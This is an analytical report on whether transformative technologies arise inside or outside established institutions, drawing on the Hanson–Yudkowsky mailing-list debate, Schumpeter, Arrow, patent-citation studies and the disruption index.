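# Whether transformative technology comes from inside or outside established institutions

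## The question and the main arguments

Steam power, electricity and the atomic bomb each changed how whole societies worked or fought. People who study or forecast technical change disagree about where the next such technology will come from. Some expect it to come from a lone inventor or a small group working apart from society, such as a colony of like-minded engineers. Others expect it to come from armies, large firms and universities, and from the competition among them, because these institutions have the money and the staff. Economists have argued over a narrower version of the question since before the First World War, usually asking whether new firms or old ones introduce new products.

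The answer affects practical decisions. A government that expects a decisive weapon to come from a rival state's programme can watch a handful of large sites. If it expects the weapon to come from a small private workshop, it has to watch a great many of them, and its officials may conclude that they can't. Research funders face a milder version of the same choice when they divide a budget between a few big laboratories and many small grants.

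### What counts as inside and outside

A transformative technology changes how a whole economy, war or way of life works. The railway is an example, unlike a stagecoach with better springs, which improves only one product line. An established institution is a government body, army, large firm or university that existed before the technology did and has its own budget and staff. A protected unit is a group that an institution pays for but frees from its ordinary routines. Examples include Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where the US wartime project designed the atomic bomb, and Xerox PARC, the research centre that the copier company Xerox opened in California in 1970. People in a protected unit may feel like rebels, but they still depend on the institution, which can close the unit.

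A connected outsider is a person or small firm that no institution directs but that uses published science, suppliers, investors and customers. An isolated enclave cuts itself off from outside exchange and tries to develop a technology with its own people and resources. Popular accounts tend to treat the two as the same because both are small and independent, but they differ in nearly everything that matters for building something. For example, an enclave that needs a lens has to make it, including the glass, whereas a connected outsider can buy one.

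A new technology also passes through three stages: the idea, the first working demonstration and large-scale use. For radio, the underlying idea came from university science, a connected outsider built the working system, and established institutions did most of the spreading. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a theory that implied electromagnetic waves, and in the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz, a professor at Karlsruhe, produced and detected them. In 1895 Guglielmo Marconi, who was 21 and held no post, sent signals over more than a kilometre at his father's estate near Bologna, using apparatus he adapted from the physicists' published work. Navies, shipping lines and large electrical companies brought radio into mass use over the next thirty years.

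Even this case does not fit the categories neatly. Oliver Lodge, a professor in Liverpool, had sent signals across a lecture theatre in 1894, and if that counts as the first working demonstration, the second stage took place inside a university. The classification also depends on the date, since Marconi's company was a start-up in 1897 but an established firm by the time broadcasting began.

Universities count as established institutions here because they have standing budgets and salaried staff. An anonymous commenter on a blog post, *The Superlative Summary* (2007), classified them the same way. The commenter agreed with the blogger that futurists underrate the extent to which major technologies come from "ordinary research institutions (large corporations, universities, governments)", but asked for wide error bars. The comment is evidence only of how people classify inventions, and other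 people would classify them differently. A professor who follows a private hunch, for example, resembles an outsider in taking orders from nobody. If universities counted as outsiders, so would radio's first stage, and only its last stage would be credited to institutions. A claim about the share of inventions that "institutions" produced therefore means little unless the reader knows whether professors are included.

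Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given date, is the current candidate for a transformative technology. Who can build it depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It also depends on what the builders release. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a group far too small to train such a model can still use one.

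### Hanson's argument from the division of labour

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most direct argument against the self-sufficient group. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) claimed that people who expect very large technical changes share a bias toward imagining future machines and communities that depend on the rest of the world far less than anything does now. Autarky is the economist's word for self-sufficiency, or doing without trade. Hanson sent the first version as a short message to a mailing list of futurists on 9 September 1999 and had expanded it into a full essay by September 2001.

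Hanson begins with biology. A cell makes most of what it needs, and a body needs little more than water, air, food and some warmth. For most of human history, a tribe of a few dozen people could also look after itself, although its members divided the work among themselves. Then towns began to specialise and trade, followed by regions and eventually the whole world. Goods sold in one place now contain parts from a second and materials from a third. Hanson argues that specialists who work near one another get far better at their specialty, and that this gain far exceeds the seemingly extravagant cost of transport.

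That last step extends the argument from wealth to invention, since technical progress consists largely of getting better at a specialty. Hanson did not dwell on it, and Chris Hibbert (2000) replied in *Re: Dreams of Autarky* that he had underemphasised it. Hibbert argued that people depend on one another for inventions and discovery as well as for goods, whereas those who worry about a sudden takeover assume that somebody can get far ahead before everyone else catches up.

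Hanson argues that clever people miss such a large dependence because it is only a few centuries old, and human minds, which evolved in tribes, have not adjusted to it. He points to the public's willingness to restrict foreign trade, apparently without realising how much of its wealth comes from trade. He thinks futurists make the same mistake when they picture the political and economic unit of the future as a self-sufficient tribe, perhaps without noticing that they do so.

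Hanson finds the pattern in six popular forecasts, most plainly in the forecast of space colonies. A colony could exchange any amount of data with Earth but could import only a tiny fraction of its physical supplies, so it would have to make nearly everything itself. He observes that a self-sufficient settlement under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone shows an interest in building one.

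Nanotechnology enthusiasts pictured a refrigerator-sized factory that would turn a software design and a few standard chemicals into any consumer product, including another factory. Hanson put manufacturing at about 15 per cent of GDP and the physical capital for manufacturing at about 5 per cent. Control over individual atoms directly promises to make only that capital cheaper. To make the rest cheaper, a single factory would have to do the work of a worldwide network of plants, mines and dumps, and handle quality control, waste and error recovery without help. That would be harder than controlling atoms and, he wrote, would require artificial intelligence far beyond what existed.

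The forecast most relevant to where technologies originate is what Hanson called the local singularity, in which one small group's technical advances let it outgrow everyone else. The world economy had doubled roughly every fifteen years over the previous century, compared with roughly every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming, and he thought another jump in the growth rate was "not crazy to imagine". But he doubted that one part of the economy could grow much faster than the rest. Computer chips get harder to shrink each year, and designers keep succeeding because a richer world spends more on the problem. When regions were isolated from each other, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

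Hanson therefore argues that a local singularity needs a technology that meets two conditions. Progress in the field must depend only on advances made within it, and a small group must be able to keep producing those advances at will. Great progress in that field alone must also be enough for the group to take over the world. He concludes, "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description".

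Hanson's essay supports only limited conclusions because its evidence is the general history of trade and growth. He doesn't count inventions or examine any enclave that tried and failed. He allows that high levels of autarky are physically possible and asks only whether people will find them worthwhile. One of his forecasts also now looks wrong. He thought single programs with broad common sense were unlikely to arrive soon, except by copying human brains, and expected software to grow smarter as a collection of dependent parts. AI companies now sell general-purpose models much like the programs he doubted. But his argument depends on a separate question, whether those companies could have built their models without the rest of the world's chips, data and published research.

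His two conditions are also stricter than the question of origins requires. A small group can originate a transformative technology without conquering anybody. It only needs to produce an idea or a working machine, and others can do the rest. Hanson's reasoning applies most strongly to the third stage, where a group would have to manufacture, supply and defend a technology on a large scale, and much less to the first.

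Near the end he writes that small isolated entities are becoming more capable, but so are small entities that stay connected, and the connected ones remain far more capable. This is an argument against enclaves, but it barely weakens the case for outsiders who stay connected. It arguably helps them, because a worldwide division of labour lets one person with a good idea buy parts and skills that no tribe could have produced, just as Marconi used glass and wire made by others.

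### How small a group could take over

David Blenkinsop (1999) replied to Hanson within about a day in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*. He agreed that the pattern existed but thought it had a simpler explanation than tribal instinct, which was that people ignore interdependence because a complicated world is easier to think about one piece at a time. He thought Hanson had done the same by calling organisms autonomous, as though they had no ecology. Blenkinsop also doubted that dependence on trade was much of a guide to whether a device would work. He imagined someone a century earlier who feared that wireless would let some empire send its armies further than ever. This person then took comfort in the thought that nobody would adopt radio because it would upset the world's interdependence. Armies did adopt radio, but it did not produce such an empire.

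He was closer to Hanson on the takeover itself. In a military coup, he wrote, a few people seize the connections that control a whole country, so an isolated technical advance would be one more way to attempt this. But technology develops through halting trial and error, which he took as evidence against a global coup by technical means alone. He half remembered an Arthur C. Clarke story in which the side with the advanced warships loses because the ships still have bugs.

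In his reply of 17 September 1999, Hanson accepted the point about trial and error but explained why he still thought the scenario differed from a coup. People have long feared that a small group would seize the world by force, so they watch for it and suppress it early. In the scenario that worried others on the list, the advance would come so suddenly that few would be watching or able to respond. Hanson said he found the usual version, in which the group is a small laboratory, hard to take seriously, and he wondered why other people's intuitions differed so much from his.

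Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would co-found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the following year, replied to him within an hour and a half. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) thought a sudden takeover would take at least a small country or a very large laboratory, by which he meant a major corporation, and that a large country was more likely than either to manage it. He thought a small laboratory might succeed only if AI had already reached the point of "semiautomated design" when somebody built the first assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds products atom by atom.

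He also wrote that if a small laboratory did build the first assembler, the world would have a real problem, because more than one large power might get hold of it. So he could imagine an outsider giving the first demonstration, but he expected states to fight over what came next.

The two men disagreed over how much technology it takes to beat an army. Yudkowsky thought that even crude nanotechnology would be enough to conquer most countries if it could get past their defences and set off small explosions in precisely chosen places. In a second message that day, Hanson accepted the estimate of size with "Fair enough", but said that Yudkowsky was vastly underestimating the difficulty of conquest and compared his plan to the schemes of the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain. Hanson also said that he had worked the comments into the essay, and the changes in the text support this. The 9 September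 version mentions only "one small group" growing big enough to take over everything. The 2001 version keeps that phrase and then describes the group as "a small country or large corporation".

Yudkowsky had already assumed a budget on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme in September 1998, in posts to the Extropians mailing list that survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He made the bold claim that he could produce an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given hardware equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project". With substantially less hardware, he allowed ten years and asked for a large part of the existing Internet. By 2008, when he and Hanson resumed the argument, it centred on AI.

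Another subscriber made a better case for the basement a week before Hanson's first post. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, divided technologies by the scale at which they work. Atomic and space technology need mines, separation plants and large rockets, which are expensive and hard to hide. Biotechnology and nanotechnology handle tiny quantities in small rooms, and they need less material, space and money each year. He therefore thought basement operations "highly probable", and doubted that any list of restricted equipment could keep up.

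Bradbury's one example is weaker than his reasoning. He had heard that a couple of scientists, he believed at Moscow State University, had built an atomic force microscope during Russia's financial collapse. This instrument maps a surface by running a very fine tip across it. The story is hearsay, the scientists apparently worked at one of the country's largest universities, and they were copying an existing instrument. Copying is much easier than inventing because the copyist knows that the thing can work. Still, his point about falling costs doesn't depend on the example, and it offers a way to distinguish between fields, which Hanson's essay doesn't. Where the necessary equipment is cheap and getting cheaper, a small group can at least reach a working demonstration.

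### Rivals who cannot hold back

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, made a separate argument from Hanson's, about what large groups are bound to do rather than what small groups can do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought no one could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a law or custom against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it, he argued, the work would continue.

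He used the same reasoning against safety rules built into the machines. He believed that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous design.

If an advance would give its owner a large advantage, and no rival can be sure that the others are abstaining, each has a reason to pursue it even if it would prefer that they all stop. But this shows only that somebody will build it. To conclude that armies and large firms will, one must also assume that they have the means and others do not, and Vinge did not make that assumption. One of the routes he listed was the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought was progressing fastest and might produce the advance first. He noted that system administrators already relied on the "group mind" of Usenet,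 a network of discussion boards, to keep their machines running. No army directed Usenet, and it was spread across the world rather than confined to an enclave.

Members of the futurists' mailing list argued over the same logic in early September 1999. *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* (den Otter, 1999) quotes at length an exchange in which Yudkowsky warned that trying to suppress nanotechnology might mean that Iraq got it instead of the United States. He maintained that trying to stop the *creation* of a technology only does more damage, though he favoured stopping the *spread* of dangerous ones. He would want Zyvex, a small American company working towards molecular manufacturing, to conquer the world as soon as it succeeded, so that nobody else could. However, he did not think Zyvex had enough resources for the programming involved.

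Den Otter agreed about Zyvex but disagreed about nearly everything else. He thought that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great success and quite possibly the reason people were still alive. He also denied that the first owner of a weapon can simply exploit its lead. He wrote that in 1945 the United States was not very far ahead of the Soviet Union and had used up its bombs on Japan, while the large and experienced Soviet armies could have held out until they had bombs of their own. His history is brief and cites no sources, but he is right to distinguish getting a weapon first from staying ahead, which usually takes factories, allies and soldiers.

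Fear of rivals drives people to pursue a technology only if they believe it is possible. Before anyone has shown that an invention works, a general or a chief executive can dismiss it and reasonably suppose that rivals are doing the same. Once it has been shown to work, the fear is strong and takes hold quickly. Navies were buying Marconi's sets within a few years of his first trials, and each had good reason to consider what the others might do. So competition explains very well why institutions adopt a technology and why they spend money on ideas that experts already rate as promising, but it explains much less about where seemingly unpromising ideas come from.

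### New firms, old firms and the motive to innovate

Economists have tried to say more precisely who has the motive. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who made innovation central to the study of capitalism, first published his theory in German before the First World War and revised it in 1926. The English translation, *The Theory of Economic Development*, appeared in 1934. It defines development as change that cannot come about through a series of tiny steps. Schumpeter remarked that adding any number of mail coaches would never produce a railway. He attributed such change to what he called new combinations of materials and forces, and he listed five kinds: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply and a new way of organising an industry.

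Schumpeter made the classic case for newcomers. He held that new combinations usually come from new firms, which grow up beside the old firms instead of out of them. In general, he wrote, "it is not the owner of stage-coaches who builds railways". But his newcomer, though outside the existing firms, depends on bankers. He must draw labour and materials away from existing uses and has no revenue from earlier production to pay for them, so he has to borrow.

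Schumpeter's entrepreneur is not necessarily an inventor. Schumpeter wrote that a new method of production need not rest on a scientific discovery, and that it could be a new way of handling a commodity commercially. His claim is mainly about who brings a novelty into use, and it is compatible with almost any answer about who had the idea. He did not intend his example of the stagecoach owners to show that institutions do not think of new things.

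Three decades later he seemed to say the opposite. In *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1942) he wrote that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine" and that progress was becoming the business of teams of trained specialists, who produce what a firm requires and make it work predictably. Many economists concluded that Schumpeter had first believed in bold entrepreneurs and later in large corporations, and that seeing American industrial laboratories between the wars had changed his mind.

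Richard Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, shows that the texts do not support this story. The 1934 translation already contains the thesis of 1942. Schumpeter writes there that as people learn to calculate more things quickly and reliably, the entrepreneur must become less important, as the military commander already had. On the page after the passage about stagecoach owners, he adds that where "great combines" break up the competitive economy, new combinations must increasingly become the internal business of a single body. He considers this change large enough to divide two epochs of capitalism. He had this theory in place by 1926, five years before he moved to the United States, so the American corporations of the 1930s cannot have inspired it.

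This makes Schumpeter more useful on the question of origins. He described a change over time, from an earlier capitalism dominated by newcomers to a later one dominated by large organisations, and that claim can be checked against dates. Langlois thinks Schumpeter's prediction is wrong because it confuses two kinds of knowledge. A team of specialists can calculate how a familiar process will behave at twice the size, but adding engineers would not let them calculate whether anyone will want something that does not yet exist.

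John Kenneth Galbraith's popular books did much to spread the idea that innovation had become routine work for corporations. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that people had already made most of the cheap and simple inventions. Only a firm with large resources could afford to develop the expensive ones that remained, and only a firm with some power over its own prices could expect to earn the money back. He concluded that an industry of a few big companies was well suited to technical progress.

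Galbraith's claim is plausible for any one field as it matures. Applied to technology as a whole, it assumes a fixed stock of possible inventions, of which people make the cheapest first. But new fields and instruments add to that stock, and some of the additions are cheap, as Bradbury expected in biotechnology and nanotechnology. The claim would then hold only for old industries, while transformative technologies tend to belong to industries that are very young or do not exist yet.

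Cost tells us who *can* innovate. Kenneth Arrow asked who has most to gain, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose that an incumbent, the firm that already serves a market, earns 100 from its current product. A new product would earn 120 and would make the old one worthless. The incumbent that introduces it swaps 100 for 120 and gains 20. A newcomer who starts with nothing gains the whole 120. If developing the product costs 50, the newcomer goes ahead and the incumbent stays put, although both have read the figures correctly. Economists call this the replacement effect: a firm gains less from an innovation that destroys profits it already earns. It gives Schumpeter's stagecoach owner a perfectly sensible reason not to build a railway. (Clayton Christensen's later theory of why well-run firms miss new markets starts from their customers instead.)

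Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that the incumbent may be making the wrong comparison. Its gain is only 20 if it would otherwise keep earning 100, but it can't keep earning 100 if a newcomer is about to introduce the product. Suppose both firms can bid for the patent. If the newcomer gets it, competition will lower prices, leaving the incumbent with 30 and the newcomer with 60. If the incumbent gets it, it will stay alone in the market and earn 120. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 90, the difference between 120 and 30. The newcomer will pay no more than 60, so the incumbent will outbid it.

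The incumbent wins the bidding whenever a single seller would earn more (here, 120) than two competing sellers would earn together (here, 90). This is normally the case, because competing sellers undercut each other.

The same method also covers a case closer to this report's subject, in which the new product is so much better that the newcomer takes the entire market.

| What happens if the incumbent does not get the new product | Incumbent earns with it | Incumbent earns without it | Most the incumbent would pay | Most the newcomer would pay |
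|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody introduces it soon | 120 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| The newcomer introduces it and the two compete | 120 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| The newcomer introduces it and takes the whole market | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

In the last row the bids are equal. The incumbent had an advantage in the middle row because it wanted to avoid competition, but when the newcomer would replace it outright, there is no competition to avoid. Transformative technologies are more likely than most to fit the last row, so in this calculation the incumbent's advantage is clearest for inventions of middling importance.

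The auction also assumes that the invention already exists, or will exist on a known date, and that both bidders know what it is worth. In a real research race, nobody knows who will finish or when. Until somebody does, the incumbent keeps collecting its 100 and the newcomer collects nothing, so the incumbent has less reason to hurry and Arrow's effect returns. A firm also cannot outbid a rival for an invention if its managers don't see the invention's value, and they are most likely to miss it when the new product serves a market that does not exist yet.

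An incumbent may also buy an invention and never use it. If the new product in the example would earn its owner only 100, no more than the old one, the incumbent would gain nothing by introducing it. It would still pay up to 70 to keep the invention from a newcomer who would pay 60, and could then leave it unused. An outsider may therefore have the idea and build the first working version, and an institution may come to own both, without the technology getting any closer to large-scale use.

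Arithmetic cannot show which of these situations is common and which is rare. In 1958, John Jewkes and two co-authors tried to find out by going through important inventions one at a time and asking who had made them.

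## What counts of inventions show

Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman studied 61 of the most important inventions of the twentieth century and concluded that individuals had made more than half of them. The economist Murray Rothbard welcomed the result in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, because it contradicted the common view that small inventors no longer mattered and that government, as the largest possible operator, would have to lead research. By his account, the people the study classed as individuals chose their own direction and had very limited resources.

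### Lists of famous inventions

Rothbard's examples show how much a count depends on how inventors are classified. One is air-conditioning, usually credited to Willis Carrier, who designed his first system in 1902 as a salaried engineer at Buffalo Forge, a maker of heating and ventilating equipment. Another is Bakelite, the first fully synthetic plastic. Its inventor, Leo Baekeland, worked for himself in a home laboratory, but he was a former university chemist who had already made a fortune selling his photographic paper business to George Eastman of Kodak. He fits the description of a connected outsider well, but hardly that of a man with very limited resources.

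The 61 inventions do not include atomic energy, the strongest single case for large institutions. Adding it would barely change the percentage, because every invention on a list counts equally. A weapon that changes how nations fight counts the same as the automatic transmission, which is on the list.

Counts of inventions also depend on who chooses the entries, and people tend to remember inventions associated with a heroic inventor. In *Inventors in the Dictionary of National Biography*, MacLeod and Nuvolari studied how the dictionary's Victorian editors chose British inventors born between 1650 and 1850, and how the editors' idea of invention influenced later accounts of the Industrial Revolution. Biographies of inventors were very common when the editors made their choices. Biographers have little to write about a laboratory that spends twenty years improving a chemical process, so a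 historian who starts from biographical sources will probably overcount individual inventors.

Statistics on whole industries can mislead in the other direction. In *Research in the Industrial Corporation*, a chapter in a later edition of their book, Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman (1969) criticised a researcher who had used such figures. They pointed out that if a few large firms dominate an industry and its technology advances quickly, the large firms may have adopted what smaller ones invented, and they knew of some notable examples.

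In *Education for Innovation* (2005), William Baumol, an economist at New York University and Princeton, proposed as a hypothesis to test that independent inventors and small new firms contribute a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, while large firms specialise in improving them step by step. If he is right, most breakthroughs come from a small part of industrial research and development spending. In 2000, some 32,000 American companies with fewer than 500 workers spent about 15 per cent of the country's total, while 167 companies that each had at least 25,000 workers spent 46 per cent.

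His main evidence is a list that the US Small Business Administration published in 1995, which includes air-conditioning, the aeroplane, FM radio, the helicopter, oral contraceptives, the personal computer and the zipper. But the list contains only innovations by small firms, so it can't show that most innovations come from them, and the agency that published it exists to promote small business. Some entries are also debatable. The integrated circuit is presumably included because of Fairchild Semiconductor, then a very young company, but Jack Kilby had built one a little earlier at the much larger Texas Instruments.

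Baumol's account of what happens after the breakthrough is more convincing. He observed that the Wright brothers' machine is a curiosity compared with a modern airliner, and that corporate laboratories probably produced most of the later gains in speed, comfort and reliability. He thought such improvements were often worth more in total than the original invention. Who "made" the aeroplane therefore depends on whether "made" refers to the first working demonstration or to large-scale use.

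Nelson (1959) argued that many of the most significant inventions still came from small workshops, even after the rise of the industrial laboratory, because technical progress is hard to predict. He added that established firms often failed to see how a radically new invention could earn money, so somebody had to found a new firm to exploit it, as happened with radio. Incumbents that fail to see an invention's value would not bid for it in Gilbert and Newbery's auction.

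A conference paper, *American Independent Inventors in an Era of Corporate R&D*, quotes the opposite view from a 1927 *New York Times* editorial, which suggested that corporate teams had already replaced the "garret inventor". The paper's counter-examples include Chester Carlson, who invented xerography, a dry photocopying process, and made his first copy in a rented room in Queens in 1938. He then spent years looking for a company that wanted the process. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research institute, and Haloid, a photographic paper firm that later became Xerox, did not bring a really successful office copier to market until 1959.

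### Half a million patents

A list of 61 inventions is too short for much statistical analysis. Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming's *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010) covers 515,816 US patents filed between 1986 and 1995. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so a heavily cited patent has probably influenced its field. Singh and Fleming treated the top 5 per cent by citations as breakthroughs. They compared patents that belonged to organisations with those that did not, and patents by teams with those by solitary inventors.

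Belonging to an organisation made more difference than working in a team. Patents from organisations were 63 per cent more likely to reach the top 5 per cent than patents from outside them, while patents from teams were 28 per cent more likely to do so than those from lone inventors. A patent from a team inside an organisation was 2.11 times as likely to reach the top 5 per cent as one from a lone inventor outside, close to the product of the two advantages (1.63 × 1.28 = 2.09).

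Those are chances per patent. The outsiders' share of all breakthroughs also depends on how many patents they file, and they filed a lot: 122,553 of the patents belonged to no organisation, against 393,263 that did. If 5 per cent of the total are breakthroughs and an organisation's patent has 1.63 times the chance of an outsider's, the numbers work out like this:

| Owner of the patent | Patents | Implied chance of a breakthrough | Implied breakthroughs |
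|---|---|---|---|
| No organisation | 122,553 | 3.4% | about 4,100 |
| An organisation | 393,263 | 5.5% | about 21,700 |

Outsiders would produce roughly one breakthrough in six. This figure is only illustrative, because the table applies the 63 per cent to raw counts, while Singh and Fleming adjusted it for other differences between the patents. Outsiders file nearly a quarter of the patents, so one in six is a poor record, and a funder who wants the best return per patent might reasonably prefer organisations. But an official who must notice every dangerous invention would need to watch outsiders too, because watching only organisations would mean missing about 4,100 breakthroughs in ten years.

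The word "organisation" also covers more than established institutions. In these data it includes universities and two-person start-ups that own their founders' patents. Marconi would have moved from one row of the table to the other when he formed a company in 1897, though he was still a newcomer. The 63 per cent therefore measures the advantage of having any organisation, even a new one, and the data probably understate what connected outsiders contribute. Citations also partly reflect visibility, because engineers are more likely to know a large company's patents than a stranger's.

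Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, found that the disadvantage of working alone depends on the kind of invention. In US patents from 1985 to 2009, lone inventors were less likely than teams to achieve a breakthrough in utility patents, which protect how a thing works, but not in design patents, which protect how it looks. Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because designs are hard to divide into parts. Specialists can work separately on a printer's paper feed and its electronics and combine them later, but two people drawing the legs and back of a chair have to keep consulting each other, because every change to one part affects the other.

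Chan and colleagues then tested this idea within utility patents, where some inventions divide into parts more easily than others. The lone inventor's disadvantage was smaller for inventions that were hard to divide, and they traced this to the cost of coordinating a team. Lone inventors also gained more than teams did from past collaboration, and those with that experience could even outperform teams on inventions that were hard to divide.

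This gives some support to the idea of the lone inventor, but much less to the idea of an inventor isolated from colleagues. The successful people in the study were working alone at the time, but they used knowledge they had picked up from colleagues. They were not necessarily outsiders either. Chan and colleagues address much of their advice to companies, which they think have undervalued employees who work alone. The results suggest that an outsider might have the best chance with an invention that one person can understand in full, which might include a new cipher or algorithm but not a jet airliner.

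### The disruption index

A patent or paper can attract many citations because it opens a new line of work or because it completes an old one. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) tried to tell the two apart using the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017 for patents. The index is based on the idea that a new work has displaced its sources if later authors cite it without them, and has developed them if later authors cite both.

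To calculate the index for a paper, one sorts the later papers into groups. Let *i* be the number that cite the new paper but none of its sources, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the sources. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The index ranges from −1, for work that only develops its sources, to 1, for work that completely replaces them. Suppose ten later papers cite only the new paper, four cite it together with its sources, and six cite only the sources. The index is (10 − 4) / 20, or 0.3. If four papers cited only the new paper and ten cited it together with its sources, the index would be −0.3, although the new paper would still have 14 citations.

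Wu and colleagues checked that the index behaved sensibly. A famous article that proposed a theory of self-organised criticality scored 0.86, while an article on the experimental realisation of Bose–Einstein condensation, which physicists had predicted long before, scored −0.58, even though the two had similar numbers of citations. Papers that won Nobel prizes had an average score that would put them among the 2 per cent most disruptive. (The condensation work also won a Nobel prize, so a low score doesn't mean that the work is unimportant.)

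Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million papers, US patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014, and found that disruption fell with each additional team member. As teams grew from one person to fifty, the disruption ranking of their work dropped by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among single-author papers, 8.6 per cent ranked in the most disruptive 5 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of papers with ten authors. But ten-person teams were 50 per cent more likely than average to write a highly cited paper. The pattern also held across papers by the same person, so it isn't explained simply by original people preferring small teams.

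Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to find an audience. The pattern held in about 90 per cent of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, two fields central to technology. Wu and colleagues pointed out that researchers in these fields publish mainly in conference proceedings, but the database indexed only journals.

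Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argued in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index partly measures the length of reference lists. If the new paper in the example above had also cited a very popular textbook, and forty other papers cited the textbook but not the new paper, *k* would rise from 6 to 46 and the index would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, even though nobody's opinion of the new paper had changed. Long reference lists make this more likely, and lists have grown. The average article in *Nature* cited 7 works in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Larger teams also tend to write longer papers that cite more.

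From 2011 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published some of its articles in a longer, online-only format but selected and reviewed them in the same way as the rest, which created a natural experiment. The online-only articles had 39 per cent more references on average, and their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero. Petersen and colleagues found that the extra references explained all of this difference.

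They then analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, controlling for the number of references and citations. The link between team size and disruption nearly vanished, and for teams of eight or more it turned positive. Going from two authors to twenty-five changed the score by 0.09 standard deviations, which they called noise. Wu and colleagues had found large effects partly because they ranked the papers by score. Most scores lie very close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper past millions of others.

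Lingfei Wu replied with two new co-authors. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team size and its negative impact on the disruption index*, ran the critics' model on papers from six different years and got the same positive result when they counted citations for five years after publication. When they counted for ten years or longer, the link turned negative again. They argued that a short window penalises small teams, whose papers often attract attention late. To rule out a difference between older and newer papers, they also compared a short and a long window for the same 676,831 papers from 2005, with nearly identical results.

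The longer window seems right for transformative technologies, which usually take decades to show their effects. So Wu and his co-authors have the stronger argument about the direction of the effect, at least for papers. But they don't report the restored effect in standard deviations, so they haven't answered the complaint that it is too small to matter. They also left out patents and software, where the evidence is still from 2019.

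The apparent effect of team size may also reflect how well team members complement one another. The blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (2026) describes a preprint by Bili Zheng and Jianhua Hou, who studied 14 million papers and attributed 75 per cent of the link between a team's make-up and its disruptiveness to this complementarity. By their measure, medium-sized teams do best in physics and single authors do best in the humanities. According to the post, the preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

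Even if small teams do disrupt more, it doesn't follow that outsiders do, because a team's size doesn't determine whether it is independent of institutions. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, who won a Nobel prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, were a team of two at IBM's laboratory in Zurich. A professor who publishes alone still has a salary and a library from a university, and often a grant. Conversely, thousands of volunteers may contribute to free software that no institution directs. The finding may be more useful to managers of large institutions, who could read it as a reason to set up small protected units.

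### Prizes, laboratories and places

Block and Keller (2008), in *Where Do Innovations Come From?*, classified 1,200 winners of the R&D 100 Awards by the organisations behind them. *R&D Magazine* has given these awards since 1963 to the hundred best new commercial products of the year. Past winners include the cash machine, the fax machine and the liquid crystal display. The study covered all the winners from three randomly chosen years in each of the four decades since 1970.

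In 1971, private firms working alone or with each other had developed 83 of the 97 American winners. By 2006 they accounted for only 27 of 88. The rest came from federal laboratories, universities and other public or non-profit bodies, often in partnership with companies, or from young firms that scientists had started with federal support. The biggest companies lost the most ground. Members of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American firms by revenue, won 38 awards on their own in 1971 and two in 2006. (Block and Keller's summary says that large firms acting alone produced about 80 per cent of American winners in the 1970s. Their own yearly figures put it nearer 40 per cent, and 80 per cent looks more like the share of private firms of every size.)

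Of the 88 American winners in 2006, 77 had federal funding, up from 41 in 1975. The actual rise was probably larger, because the 1975 count included any firm that got at least 1 per cent of its revenue from the government, whereas the 2006 count included only cases with evidence that the money had gone to the unit responsible for the product.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato later cited the 77 innovations as "fully dependent" on federal research support. José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, objected in *Where do innovations really come from?* (2016) that an innovation can receive some federal money without depending on it. He also objected to the classification, because it puts an innovation that a company and a university make together entirely in the public or mixed category, however much of the work the company did. It does the same with a product from a recent university spinoff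 that has a federal grant, even if the spinoff chose the project and did the work itself.

Ricón recounted the 2006 winners with a separate category for mixed teams and got 53 private innovations, 27 public and 27 mixed. The recount is rough, because his private category includes foreign firms, which Block and Keller mostly left out, and the numbers add up to 107. Even so, it shows that the claim that public bodies dominate depends heavily on how the winners are classified. Ricón accepted the other main finding, that collaboration has become more important.

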